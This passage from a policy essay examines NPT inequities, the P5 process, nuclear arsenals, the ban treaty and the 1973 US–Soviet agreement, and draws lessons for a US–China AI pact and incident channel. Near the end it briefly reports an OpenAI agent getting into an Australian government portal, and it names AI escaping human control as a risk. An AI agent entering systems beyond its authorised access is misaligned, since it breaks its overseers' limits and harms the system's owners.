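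Some states agreed to the treaty under pressure, and all of them agreed to the terms of 1968. Those terms don't forbid enriching uranium for peaceful use, but supplier countries have since tried to stop more states from doing it. Enrichment plants make fuel for power stations and can also make material for bombs. The United Arab Emirates agreed to renounce enrichment permanently in a deal with the United States. Tannenwald reports that South Korea, a close American ally, found it deeply unfair that Washington allowed Japan, but not South Korea, to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. She writes that to non-nuclear states this looks like the haves pulling up the drawbridge behind them. Those states' signatures on the original treaty do little to answer this complaint.

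The rules also changed in India's favour. Supplier countries had formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group mainly in response to India's 1974 explosion, to tighten controls on nuclear exports. In September 2008, after President Bush had negotiated a civilian nuclear trade deal with India, the group exempted India from its rule against selling to countries that do not open all their nuclear plants to inspection. India put its civilian plants under inspection but kept its weapons, and so gained the access to nuclear trade that other states had given up the bomb to get. Indian leaders saw the exemption as correcting an old injustice. Pakistan asked for the same treatment, did not get it, and then blocked talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons.

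### Whether unfairness weakens compliance

A treaty can be unfair and still work. Conservative critics of arms control argue that governments decide about nuclear weapons on security grounds, and that complaints about fairness are mostly excuses. Christopher Ford, an American non-proliferation official under President George W. Bush, observed in an essay for the Hudson Institute that disputes between haves and have-nots over other military technologies have not usually been framed as questions of fairness.

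Tannenwald replies that many of the states complaining have no interest in building a bomb, so their complaints can't be an excuse for building one. Her evidence is the diplomatic record. At the 1995 conference, the parties extended the treaty but failed to agree on a final declaration, mainly because of disputes over disarmament, according to a study by Cecilia Albin that Tannenwald draws on. At later meetings, non-aligned states refused stricter inspections, which would have fallen mainly on them. A Brazilian delegate said that states should avoid widening the gap between the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear states. But Brazil enriches uranium and had its own reasons to dislike closer inspection, so it is impossible to tell from public statements how much of the refusal came from principle.

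Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, examined the arguments for and against a link between disarmament and non-proliferation more systematically. He sorted them by type of cause: security calculations, bargaining within the treaty's institutions, norms, domestic politics, and psychology. He then compared the strength of each side's reasoning. In *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, an International Security summary for policymakers, he reported a modest positive link. Signs that the nuclear powers are committed to disarmament should increase support for non-proliferation, though many other things matter more to particular governments.

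Fairness was the strongest reason Knopf found for expecting a link. People who think someone has broken a bargain with them often refuse to cooperate even when cooperating would benefit them, and governments may do the same. A non-nuclear state might therefore decline to help enforce the treaty against Iran without wanting Iran to have a bomb. Knopf also found that non-nuclear states care less about the number of warheads than about policies that show whether the nuclear powers mean to keep their weapons forever. This would explain why large cuts since the Cold War have earned so little gratitude. But Knopf weighed causal arguments and did not measure an effect, and he warned that careless disarmament could push allies who rely on American protection to seek their own nuclear weapons.

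Researchers have used statistics to test whether the treaty itself restrains anyone, which is difficult because countries with no desire for a bomb are also the most likely to sign. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), and still found that countries that had ratified the NPT were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* is more skeptical. It discusses thirteen quantitative studies with varied results, and asks whether statistics can isolate the treaty's effect at all, given how few countries have ever sought the bomb. Even if Fuhrmann and Lupu are right, their finding about membership does not show whether the same members would have complied more, or helped more with enforcement, under a fairer treaty.

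Smetana and O'Mahoney (2021), in *NPT as an antifragile system*, studied what happens after a state defies the rules of the nuclear non-proliferation regime. "Antifragile" is Nassim Taleb's term for a system that improves under stress. They examined India's nuclear explosion of 1974 and the discovery after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had a secret nuclear weapons programme. In each case they asked whether other states condemned the act, drew closer together, clarified the rules and created new ones. They counted the outcome as an improvement if the regime gained members or new tools for its original purpose.

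By that measure it improved both times. Canada, which had supplied the reactor India used, cut off nuclear assistance at once. Suppliers tightened their controls, and Italy, South Korea and Japan ratified the treaty within two years, partly because Canada and the United States made them fear losing their nuclear supplies. After Iraq, the IAEA gained the power to look for undeclared activities, under an additional agreement that was in force in 136 states by the end of 2020.

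This is good evidence against repeated predictions that the NPT is about to collapse, but much weaker evidence that unfairness does no harm. The new tools in both cases were mostly controls on states without nuclear weapons, so the same steps that made the regime more effective also made its burdens more unequal. Smetana and O'Mahoney also caution that India and Iraq were not core members. Their findings may not hold if a nuclear-weapon state rejected the treaty's purpose, or if violations became frequent.

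The studies suggest that resentment of the NPT has reduced cooperation more than it has reduced compliance. Governments that think the treaty is unfair have mostly stayed in it and kept their basic promise, but many have resisted doing anything further. Such resistance would matter more for an AI agreement, because its members would have to keep accepting new limits.

### The same complaints about an AI pact

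A pact that also restricted the countries that wrote it would largely avoid the complaint about unequal rights, because no country would be allowed to build what the others had given up. The leading countries would still keep the head start that their existing models give them.

The complaint about broken promises would be different under an AI cap. The nuclear powers are comfortable with an NPT that never leads to disarmament, because they lose nothing by delaying. Under an AI cap, Washington and Beijing would forgo products and military uses every day, so they would have a strong reason to end it. Excluded states would have to worry that the two might lift the limits for themselves before it was safe, or replace them with looser ones that only American and Chinese companies could use. A promise of equal restraint would need protection against lifting the limits too early as well as against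 delay.

The complaint about who sets the limit would apply almost equally to a US-Chinese AI agreement. Washington and Beijing would choose the limit knowing which models their companies already had and which ones other countries were about to build. They could also exempt a favoured partner, as the nuclear suppliers exempted India. Their choices would be easier to trust if they were bound by the limit too, but India and Brazil would still have no part in making them. The NPT's defenders can at least answer this complaint by pointing out that nearly every government in the world has signed the treaty, whereas a US-Chinese pact would start with only two signatories.

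## The P5 process and the disarmament promise

The NPT promises disarmament talks but sets no deadline and appoints no one to monitor compliance. Since 2009 the P5 have discussed this promise mainly among themselves, in meetings known as the P5 process. Most other states think this is inadequate and have pressed for more through a court, a rival treaty and the NPT's own review conferences, with limited success.

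### What the five discuss and what they disclose

Britain's defence secretary proposed the meetings in February 2008, and officials of the five governments first met in London in September 2009. They had held seven full conferences by 2016, and many of their later meetings have been at expert level. The chair rotates, passing from Russia to China in 2024 and to Britain in September 2025. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) collects the five governments' public statements.

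The five compare their policies on when they might use nuclear weapons, and discuss how to verify cuts and bring the test ban into force. They also spend a good deal of time on other countries' duties. From 2011 they discussed how to respond if a state left the NPT, and urged every country to accept stricter inspections. In their first statement, they noted that Article VI applies to all parties to the treaty. This is legally correct, but only five of those parties acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

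Outsiders learn little about what happens at P5 meetings. Non-nuclear states first attended a briefing at one of the P5 conferences in February 2015, more than five years after the process began. In its notice of a December 2024 meeting in Dubai, China reported a "candid discussion on nuclear doctrines" but gave no details. Russia's notice of a July 2024 session in Geneva included little more than the date, the participants and the next chair.

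The process has produced a few documents. A working group led by China spent four years on a glossary of nuclear terms, which the five published in 2015. The glossary is useful because the Chinese word usually translated as "deterrence" can also cover coercion, and negotiators who miss the difference may badly misunderstand each other. In 2014 the five agreed on a common framework for their national reports, with shared headings, but each government decided what to put under them, and China has never published the size of its arsenal.

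The best-known product of the P5 process is the joint statement of 3 January 2022, in which the five affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used nearly the same words in 1985. According to MIA's *Five permanent Security Council members issue statement on nukes*, the five added that they must prevent the further spread of nuclear weapons. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days President Putin put its nuclear forces on heightened alert. The statement did not forbid this, because it describes a shared belief and commits nobody to a particular policy. Leaders can therefore repeat it without giving up much, as Trump, Xi and Putin did in Shenzhen.

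Defenders of the process value regular dialogue. ExchangeMonitor's *NPT review conference president urges sustained dialogue among nuclear powers* (2026) reports that Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided over the 2026 NPT review conference, called continued engagement among the five critical to reducing risks. The Dubai meeting supports this view. It took place about two weeks after Russia widened the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons, while three of the other governments taking part were arming Ukraine. Questioning Russian officials directly was surely better than having to guess. Outsiders can't tell whether the talks have ever prevented a mistake, though, and any such success would probably stay secret.

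Critics complain that risk reduction has replaced disarmament. The six conference statements from 2009 to 2015 contain deadlines for the glossary and the national reports, but no target or date for reducing arsenals. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* accuses the nuclear-armed states of refusing to comply with their obligation. Melissa Parke, who directs the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, told delegates in November 2026 that "there is no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability," as quoted in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

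Parke's objection goes too far as a criticism of the meetings, since existing arsenals can be handled more or less dangerously. The complaint about the missing timetable is harder to answer, because talks that make a nuclear arsenal safer to keep may also make it easier to keep indefinitely. Only a commitment to reduce their arsenals would show that the five states don't intend to keep them indefinitely.

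### The size of the arsenals

The most widely used public estimates of nuclear arsenals come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In its yearbook chapter *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, down from a peak of about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number in military stockpiles, available for use, rose by about 130 in a year to 9,745. SIPRI's (2026) breakdown by country shows that the P5 own almost all of them.

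| State | Usable warheads, January 2025 | Usable warheads, January 2026 | Total including retired, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 225 |

Part of the Russian increase reflects new information about old weapons, but the upward trend is still fairly clear. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other state, Britain raised its ceiling from 225 to 260 warheads in 2021, and President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal in March 2026.

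Outsiders are also finding it harder to check the size of these arsenals. Britain stopped publishing its warhead numbers in 2021, and France announced the same policy along with its warhead increase. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, used to provide official counts. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped supplying data, the United States withheld its own data in response that year, and the treaty expired without a successor in February 2026. Kristensen and Korda now rely largely on public reports, observation of military forces and estimates of how much bomb material each country has made. They put Russia's usable stockpile at about 4,400 warheads, while the head of US Strategic Command put it at about 4,600, a difference nearly as large as Britain's whole arsenal.

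Governments have reasons for secrecy that aren't merely self-serving. A country with few weapons may fear that an enemy who could count and locate them would be tempted to destroy them in a first strike. But whatever the motive, non-nuclear states cannot tell from official figures whether the five are keeping their promise, and depend instead on a handful of researchers in Stockholm and Washington.

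### The court and the ban treaty

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. On 8 July 1996 the Court ruled that this would generally be illegal, but said it could not decide whether it would be illegal in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges had split seven to seven on this main question, and the president's casting vote decided it. They agreed unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament and bring them to a conclusion.

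That reading of Article VI strengthened non-nuclear states' legal argument, but they could not enforce it because the opinion was advisory. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sought a binding judgment in 2014 by suing all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases, ruling that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The president's casting vote again decided the British case. Britain then narrowed its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, which now excludes cases about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states have also agreed to have them heard.

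Meanwhile, other governments had shifted the discussion from the security of states to the weapons' effects on people. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in March 2013, February 2014 and December 2014. Attendance grew from 127 states to 158. None of the P5 attended the first two, but the United States and Britain attended the third, in Vienna. A central finding was that no government or international body could adequately help the survivors of a nuclear explosion in a populated area. The humanitarian argument gave countries with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed enemies a claim to be heard, because fallout and a collapse in food supplies would affect them too.

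Austria ended the Vienna conference with a pledge to fill the "legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and more than 120 states eventually endorsed it. At their 2016 conference, the P5 objected to disarmament approaches that ignored strategic conditions. The General Assembly opened negotiations anyway, but no nuclear-armed state took part. On 7 July 2017 the negotiating states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands, a NATO member, voting against and Singapore abstaining.

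The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons places the same obligations on all its parties. Under its first article, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, make or possess nuclear weapons, or to threaten to use them. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, and by 30 November 2026 it had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, together slightly more than half the world's countries.

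The treaty has not led any state to disarm. The nuclear-armed states have not joined, and most of its parties had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. The Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the treaty's first review conference by a group that shares the treaty's aim, concedes that the treaty "has not put adequate pressure" on the nuclear-weapon states to disarm. The treaty also does not specify which international body would verify that a nuclear-armed state had disarmed, so such a state would have to settle that before it could be sure what joining involved.

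Most countries under American protection have also stayed out of the treaty. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026), Japan and South Korea oppose it, while Australia and the Marshall Islands are undecided. The Marshall Islands took nine governments to court over disarmament but rely on the United States for their defence.

The treaty's main effect has probably been on what the nuclear powers can plausibly claim. Before 2017 they could point to near-universal NPT membership as evidence that other states accepted the existing order, at least for now. Since then, about a hundred governments have signed a text that treats possession of nuclear weapons as wrong for everyone. The parties adopted a declaration attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" at the review conference that closed on 4 December 2026 (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review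 Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). The treaty has therefore reduced the legitimacy of the nuclear powers' position in the sociological sense without changing their legal rights.

The nuclear weapons ban treaty also has some practical uses that don't require the P5's help. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to set up an international mechanism to help people harmed by nuclear use and testing. They put off creating a trust fund, so it is not yet known who will pay in the long run.

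### Three review conferences without agreement

The NPT's parties meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt conclusions only by consensus. They last agreed on a substantive document in 2010. The 2015 conference broke down over plans for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant its troops had occupied. Elbahtimy recalls in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an observer's account of the 2026 conference, that those clashes hid many delegates' disappointment with drafts they thought weak.

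The third failure came in New York on 22 May 2026. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes how the text shrank over four drafts. The early version included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely in 1995 did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. It also criticised the expansion of arsenals and called for a successor to New START. The last draft included none of this, but it still had the sentence about nuclear war never being fought.

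One deletion bears directly on AI. The first draft referred to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, which the United States and China had affirmed in Lima eighteen months before, but the last draft did not. The UN account doesn't identify who objected, so the nuclear powers may not be to blame, but the other parties failed to get even this existing promise into a document that they and the nuclear powers would share.

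The conference finally failed because the parties could not agree on a paragraph about Iran, not because of nuclear disarmament. Viet never put the document to them for adoption. The United States then proposed adopting at least the section on improving future reviews. Russia, China and Iran opposed this, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The next conference is in 2031.

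Any of the treaty's 191 parties can block a result at a review conference, not just the P5. But the rule favours the nuclear powers even when another state uses it, because a failed conference makes no joint finding on whether they have met their obligations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers after the conference that they were wrong to expect other states to keep their promises regardless. So far, though, the other states mostly have, and the consequences for the five have been embarrassment and some lost cooperation on inspections.

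### Reporting duties for an AI pact

The nuclear powers made a promise of restraint that nobody could measure. They control most of the evidence about whether they have kept it, and they face no set penalty if they haven't. An AI pact could have the same problems even if the governments that signed it sincerely meant to restrain themselves.

A limit on training is easier to measure than a duty to negotiate, because a run either exceeds 10²⁴ operations or it doesn't. The weak points would be exemptions, secret projects and changes to the limit. The United States and China would need to report every large training run and every exemption they granted. The treaty would need to set out the reporting form, because the two countries could leave out anything awkward if they wrote it later.

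Someone else would have to check the reports, as New START shows. The United States and Russia monitored each other under that treaty, and the rest of the world learned the figures only as a by-product. When the two stopped exchanging data in 2023, other countries had no right to keep receiving it. If an AI pact gave Washington and Beijing a veto, as the draft superintelligence treaty does, the veto would have to exclude inspectors' findings about those two governments, and the findings would have to go to every party. The inspectors could keep designs and security details confidential and still report whether a limit had been broken, much as the IAEA gives its members conclusions about nuclear plants without publishing the blueprints.

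Reviews every five years would be far too slow for AI, so the parties might meet annually. They could decide compliance by majority vote, with the government under review abstaining. The United States and China would object that other states might use such votes to pursue unrelated disputes, and the argument over Iran shows that this worry is reasonable. Limiting the vote to whether the inspectors' factual finding was sound would help, though probably not enough to satisfy either government.

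Penalties are the hardest part. The obvious penalty, releasing other states from their limits if a leading power breaks its own, would multiply the danger the pact was meant to contain. It would be safer to penalize only the offender, for example by suspending its vote on changes to the limits or requiring it to pay into a benefit-sharing fund. A great power could refuse to pay, but it would at least be refusing a specific obligation in public, which the P5 have never had to do under Article VI.

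The existing agreements need much less. The Arms Control Association wants the five to hold technical talks on the risks of AI in nuclear systems and report regularly on their progress. The United States and China could start with the promise they made in Lima. They could also publish a yearly note on the incident channel, covering how often they used it, for what kinds of incident, and whether they warned any third country affected. These would be self-reports, with the same weakness as those of the P5, but a country such as Australia could check the claim about warnings because it would know whether it had been warned.

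## Allied fears after the 1973 Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement

On 22 June 1973, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which commits their governments to urgent talks whenever a nuclear conflict seems possible. Although it placed no duties on other countries, the US allies West Germany and France objected, as did China, each for its own reasons. Their objections are a fair guide to what might trouble excluded states about a US–China channel for AI incidents.

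### From a Soviet proposal to an American text

The idea came from Soviet negotiators, who proposed in July 1970 that the two superpowers jointly prevent or punish "provocative" acts by other nuclear powers, which could have meant Britain and France as well as China. Washington refused and told its NATO allies at once, according to *The Real Question…Europe's Security* by Kleiman (1973), an American journalist in Europe.

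At the Moscow summit of May 1972, the Soviets offered a milder treaty, in which both countries would renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. This threatened the defence of western Europe, because NATO relied on nuclear weapons to deter a much larger Soviet army. The Americans asked whether they could still use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked an ally with conventional forces. The Soviets replied that the Americans could, but that both sides should "localize" their use and avoid striking each other (State Department Office of the Historian, *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon*). A nuclear war might then have destroyed Germany and Poland while sparing the United States and the Soviet Union.

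Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, did not want to accept the proposal or to rebuff Brezhnev. He thought patient negotiation could make the proposal harmless, and he asked the British for help. Thomas Brimelow, a senior Foreign Office official, came to Washington on 10 August 1972 and worked on a new draft with Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt. The British called the project "Hullabaloo", a name the historian Stephen Twigge later used for a 2009 article on it. Brimelow noted in his record, published by the National Security Archive, that no American official outside the White House knew of the Soviet proposals and that Kissinger had consulted no other NATO government.

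Brimelow would have preferred to drop the matter. He expected that any text Moscow could accept would weaken confidence in the American deterrent and raise new doubts in NATO. But he didn't think he could dissuade the White House, so he tried to make the text as harmless as possible, mainly by stressing that the United States would keep its treaty commitments. Britain was also badly placed to refuse to help with the draft, because it wanted American help to modernise its nuclear missiles. Another British official collected the American options on the same visit. The British records describe no bargain linking the two matters.

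China, which was not an American ally, learned of the proposal before most of NATO. On 4 August 1972 Kissinger told Huang Hua, China's ambassador to the UN, that he had discussed it only with China and, in less detail, Britain. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1972) also records his promise to tell China of every step in advance.

In May 1973 Kissinger gave Chinese diplomats the current draft of the agreement and an earlier Soviet draft, with American comments on the changes. Both drafts are in the CIA's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973), a declassified White House record. The final wording is in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement on the prevention of nuclear war* (1974).

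| Point | Soviet draft | Text signed in June 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the danger of nuclear war | An obligation | An objective of policy |
| Nuclear wars to exclude | Between the two parties | Also between either party and another country |
| When the two must consult | At any risk of nuclear conflict, even one between other states | When the conflict could involve at least one of the two |
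| Whom they may inform | Allies | Allies, other governments and the UN |
| Commitments left intact | Those in treaties and agreements | Also those in "other appropriate documents" |

The narrower wording was an improvement for outsiders. The Soviet draft would have required the superpowers to step in together in a nuclear crisis between, say, China and India, even if neither superpower was at risk. The change also helped Kissinger avoid any impression of a condominium, one of his stated aims.

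### Two readings of Article IV

If a dispute might draw either party into a nuclear war, even a dispute that other countries started, Article IV requires both parties to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert the risk. Under Article VI, nothing in the agreement affects the right of self-defence, the UN Charter or either party's obligations to its allies.

The agreement can easily be read as harmless. The United States and the Soviet Union, each able to destroy much of the world, promised to talk if there was a risk of nuclear war. They would probably have talked anyway, as they had over the hotline during the 1967 Middle East war. Article II also commits both to refrain from force against each other, each other's allies and other countries where it might endanger peace. Kissinger told the Chinese that if the Soviet Union attacked another country without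 first consulting Washington, the United States would have a legal basis for resisting that it otherwise lacked.

The less comfortable reading depends on the words "every effort". Suppose East and West German troops had clashed on their border and each side blamed the other. Washington would have had to consult Moscow at once, and the easiest way to avert a nuclear war might have been to press West Germany to give way. Article VI preserved the American duty to defend West Germany from attack, but it gave the West Germans no say in what the superpowers settled before an attack. Kissinger's public explanation was consistent with this reading. He called the agreement a restraint on both sides' diplomacy, not a guide to action once war had broken out, and said it might have prevented several of the Berlin crises.

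The two governments also described the agreement differently in public. Brezhnev spoke of a new "special responsibility" for preventing war, while Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly said it did not "mean a hell of a lot". Kissinger told a Chinese envoy that in the summit talks Brezhnev was trying to prove "total solidarity on a global basis". Their conversation, printed in *Political Turmoil in the United States, June 1973–September 1974*, also covered Brezhnev's speech at the White House on 18 June, from which the Americans had persuaded him to cut three paragraphs attacking critics of the two countries' cooperation. The next day Scowcroft (1973), Kissinger's deputy at the White House, sent the Chinese the deleted paragraphs, in which Brezhnev complained that people were accusing the superpowers of planning to impose their will on others.

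### Bonn, Paris and Beijing

West Germans worried mainly about protection. A member of their cabinet told Kleiman that only three other NATO leaders had known of the agreement before the signing: Chancellor Willy Brandt, President Georges Pompidou of France and Prime Minister Edward Heath of Britain. By this account, all three learned of it late and promised to keep it secret. In fact, Heath's officials had been secretly helping with the text since the previous summer. Brandt kept his promise so strictly that he didn't tell his own foreign and defence ministers. He sent Washington comments on the draft, but none of his senior advisers had studied it.

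After the signing, the West German foreign minister flew to Washington at short notice, and the defence minister, Georg Leber, raised the matter there a few days later. Leber came home with assurances that the agreement would lapse the moment the East attacked a NATO member, and that an attack on one ally would still count as an attack on all. A Bonn newspaper, the *General-Anzeiger*, doubted that this was enough, because the United States might still try talking to Moscow before risking a nuclear war for Europe. No assurance could have removed that doubt entirely, because it came less from the agreement than from the size of the Soviet arsenal, which made any American nuclear threat on Europe's behalf dangerous to carry out.

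The French objected more to their lower rank. Between 1958 and 1962, President Charles de Gaulle had repeatedly asked Washington for the kind of right to be consulted that Brezhnev now had, and Washington had refused. Nixon assured the French that he would "fight against the idea of a Soviet-U.S. condominium", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, was not convinced, and that autumn he publicly accused the two powers of condominium.

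China objected on principle and out of self-interest. When Huang Hua replied to the first Soviet proposal in August 1972, he said it would leave the superpowers free to threaten countries with few or no nuclear weapons, and asked what equality would then remain between big and small states. He proposed that all countries negotiate a complete ban, starting with a promise by nuclear powers not to use the weapons against anyone. China was a small nuclear power with a hostile Soviet army on its border. Kissinger told the Chinese that Brezhnev had said to him on a hunting trip that the United States and the Soviet Union shared a duty to stop China from becoming a major nuclear power, and that he had rejected the idea. Kissinger had an interest in telling the Chinese this, but the remark he attributed to Brezhnev fits the Soviet proposal of 1970.

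The later drafts did not satisfy Beijing either. It denounced the agreement as "U.S.-Soviet nuclear hegemony", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, and turned down a matching US–China declaration on consultation because Moscow could use it to promote its own bilateral deals. Nixon then promised unilaterally, in *Letter From President Nixon to Chinese Premier Zhou En-lai*, that the United States would fully discuss any Article IV consultation with China before starting it and would not conclude it until China had given its view.

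This promise was more than Leber got, and Nixon could hardly have kept it. Three days after writing the letter, he signed a treaty that required him to consult Moscow "immediately" in an emergency, so in a crisis lasting a few hours he would have had to break his word to one government or the other.

### The test of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Soviet leaders had learned of the plan a few days earlier and flown Soviet families out of both countries, but they had not warned Washington. They could argue that Article IV did not yet apply, because nobody was threatening to use nuclear weapons. For two weeks each superpower sent arms to the side it supported.

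The superpowers then made the kind of joint decision the French had feared. Kissinger flew to Moscow and agreed with Brezhnev on the text of a ceasefire, which the Security Council adopted on 22 October. China refused to take part in the vote. Israel, whose army was winning by then, saw the terms only after the superpowers had settled them.

Fighting continued, and on 24 October President Anwar Sadat of Egypt asked the United States and the Soviet Union to send troops to enforce the ceasefire. Brezhnev proposed a joint force and warned that he might otherwise act alone. Shortly before midnight in Washington, Kissinger and other senior officials raised the alert level of American forces around the world, including nuclear forces. In a reply sent in Nixon's name, the United States refused a joint force and said that a Soviet intervention would violate Article II of the June agreement. Sadat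 withdrew his request, and the Security Council set up a UN force that excluded troops from its five permanent members.

These events count against the charge of condominium in its simple form. Egypt invited the superpowers to police the Middle East together, and the United States put its forces on alert to avoid it. Jobert nevertheless told the French parliament on 12 November that their "effective condominium" had reduced the international community to impotence, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 30644 From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*. He had a point about the ceasefire, but the superpowers had come closer to war in October than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis, and France was powerless as much because of their rivalry as because of their cooperation.

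The evidence on the West German fear was mixed. The United States had not let its promise to consult Moscow delay a show of force, which should have reassured Bonn, but it had not consulted its allies either. Kissinger told the British ambassador during the night, and NATO's council heard only after the order had gone out, although the alert covered American forces stationed in allied countries and a Soviet response might have fallen there. Kissinger said in defence that there had been no time. He also resented that most of the allies had refused to let American aircraft use their bases or airspace to supply Israel. The war did not test whether the United States would still defend Europe, because nobody attacked a NATO member.

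The Soviet attack on China that Kissinger had warned of never came, but it is hard to give the agreement much credit for that. Kleiman doubted at the time that it could stop Moscow if Soviet leaders thought a strike necessary, and Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that it had achieved little that was positive.

### The Ottawa Declaration

NATO's foreign ministers tried to settle the quarrel by adopting a Declaration on Atlantic Relations in Ottawa on 19 June 1974, which the allies' leaders signed in Brussels a week later. The United States restated its commitment to Europe's defence and promised not to accept any situation that exposed its allies to pressure likely to deprive them of their freedom. The allies acknowledged that the British and French nuclear forces added to NATO's deterrent, which gave France some of the recognition it wanted. They also resolved to keep one another fully informed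 and to consult frankly and in good time, even about events outside the NATO area.

The declaration was only partly a response to the nuclear agreement. Kissinger had called for a new statement of Atlantic aims in April 1973, before the agreement was public, as part of his "Year of Europe". Jobert warned him in a private message that nobody would sincerely accept the American drafts (Jobert, in *Message From French Foreign Minister Jobert to the President’s Assistant for National*). In the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973), dated 30 June, Kissinger describes a plan for the United States, Britain, France and West Germany to agree on the outline first, presumably before the other eleven members of NATO saw it.

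The promise to consult included no procedure. It did not say how quickly Washington must inform its allies of an alert, or whether it needed their agreement to alert forces based in their countries. Nixon went from Brussels to another summit in Moscow. Of the three leaders who had known about the nuclear agreement in advance, Pompidou had died and Brandt and Heath had left office. These changes probably helped the new declaration, in which China had no part, pass more smoothly.

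### Consultation, commitments and warning for an AI channel

Consultation before the signing improved the 1973 text. The British got a firmer statement of American commitments, and Kissinger narrowed Article IV with Chinese objections in mind. But neither Britain nor China spoke for West Germany, and consulting only a few governments made the others more suspicious. Britain's early role also did not keep it close to Washington. *A strained partnership* describes British-American relations in these years as so tense that even intelligence and nuclear cooperation stopped for a time.

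The United States and China have not yet said publicly what counts as an AI incident, so they could still show other governments a draft definition. Those governments' technical staff would need to read it. Relying on a confidential call to a prime minister would repeat the mistake made with Brandt, because the prime minister may not tell the national cybersecurity agency.

A clause like Article VI would be easy to add. It could state that the channel does not affect either country's existing duties to warn or assist others. This would mainly help American allies such as Japan and Australia, which already have such arrangements. A country without them would need a new promise, because the clause would protect only existing commitments.

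Article V of the 1973 agreement leaves each party "free to inform" other governments about consultations. That is worth copying, since neither China nor the United States could then object if the other warned a third country such as Australia. But the article only permits disclosure, so both parties could stay silent. A better clause would require them to warn any country whose systems an incident had reached, perhaps within a day, while letting them withhold technical details that would help an attacker. The yearly note on the channel's use, suggested earlier, would come too late for a country already under attack.

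Nixon's letter to Zhou shows the risk of promising too much. No government can fully consult everyone affected before it answers an urgent call from a rival. It can consult them beforehand about the rules, then tell them promptly when it uses the channel. Before October 1973, for example, NATO could have agreed on what an American alert would mean for bases in Europe, which there was no time to negotiate on the night of the alert.

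The AI channel gives outsiders less cause for alarm than the 1973 agreement did. As published, it does not oblige the two powers to make "every effort" to end a crisis, and it does not weaken any promise to defend another country. The two arrangements would be more alike if Washington and Beijing added a joint emergency procedure, such as an agreement to shut down a dangerous model wherever people were using it. Other countries might then lose a service they depended on because the two powers had judged the risk too high. Their governments would have the same complaint as the West Germans, that two other states had settled a crisis in a way that harmed them.

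China has also gone from outsider to participant, and other states can now ask Beijing the question it raised in 1972 about equality between big and small countries. Most of the states outside the AI channel have no equivalent of NATO, where the Europeans could at least make the Americans answer for what they had done.

But excluded states may also have information to offer. In a nuclear crisis, the two superpowers controlled most of the weapons and usually knew before anyone else how serious it was. An AI incident may show up first in a third country, as it did when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal. Australia would then hold information that both Washington and Beijing needed. This is a practical reason to let other governments report through the channel as well as receive warnings from it.

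## Whether lower catastrophic risk can justify deciding for others

The strongest argument for a great-power AI agreement is that it could prevent a disaster for everyone. An AI system that escaped human control, or helped a terrorist make a deadly virus, could kill people in Ghana and Peru as well as in the United States and China. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading systems, so the two governments could remove much of the danger by limiting companies they already regulate. A treaty among more than 190 countries would take years to negotiate while the danger continued. People in Ghana and Peru therefore have good reason to accept a fast deal between Washington and Beijing, even though nobody consulted their governments.

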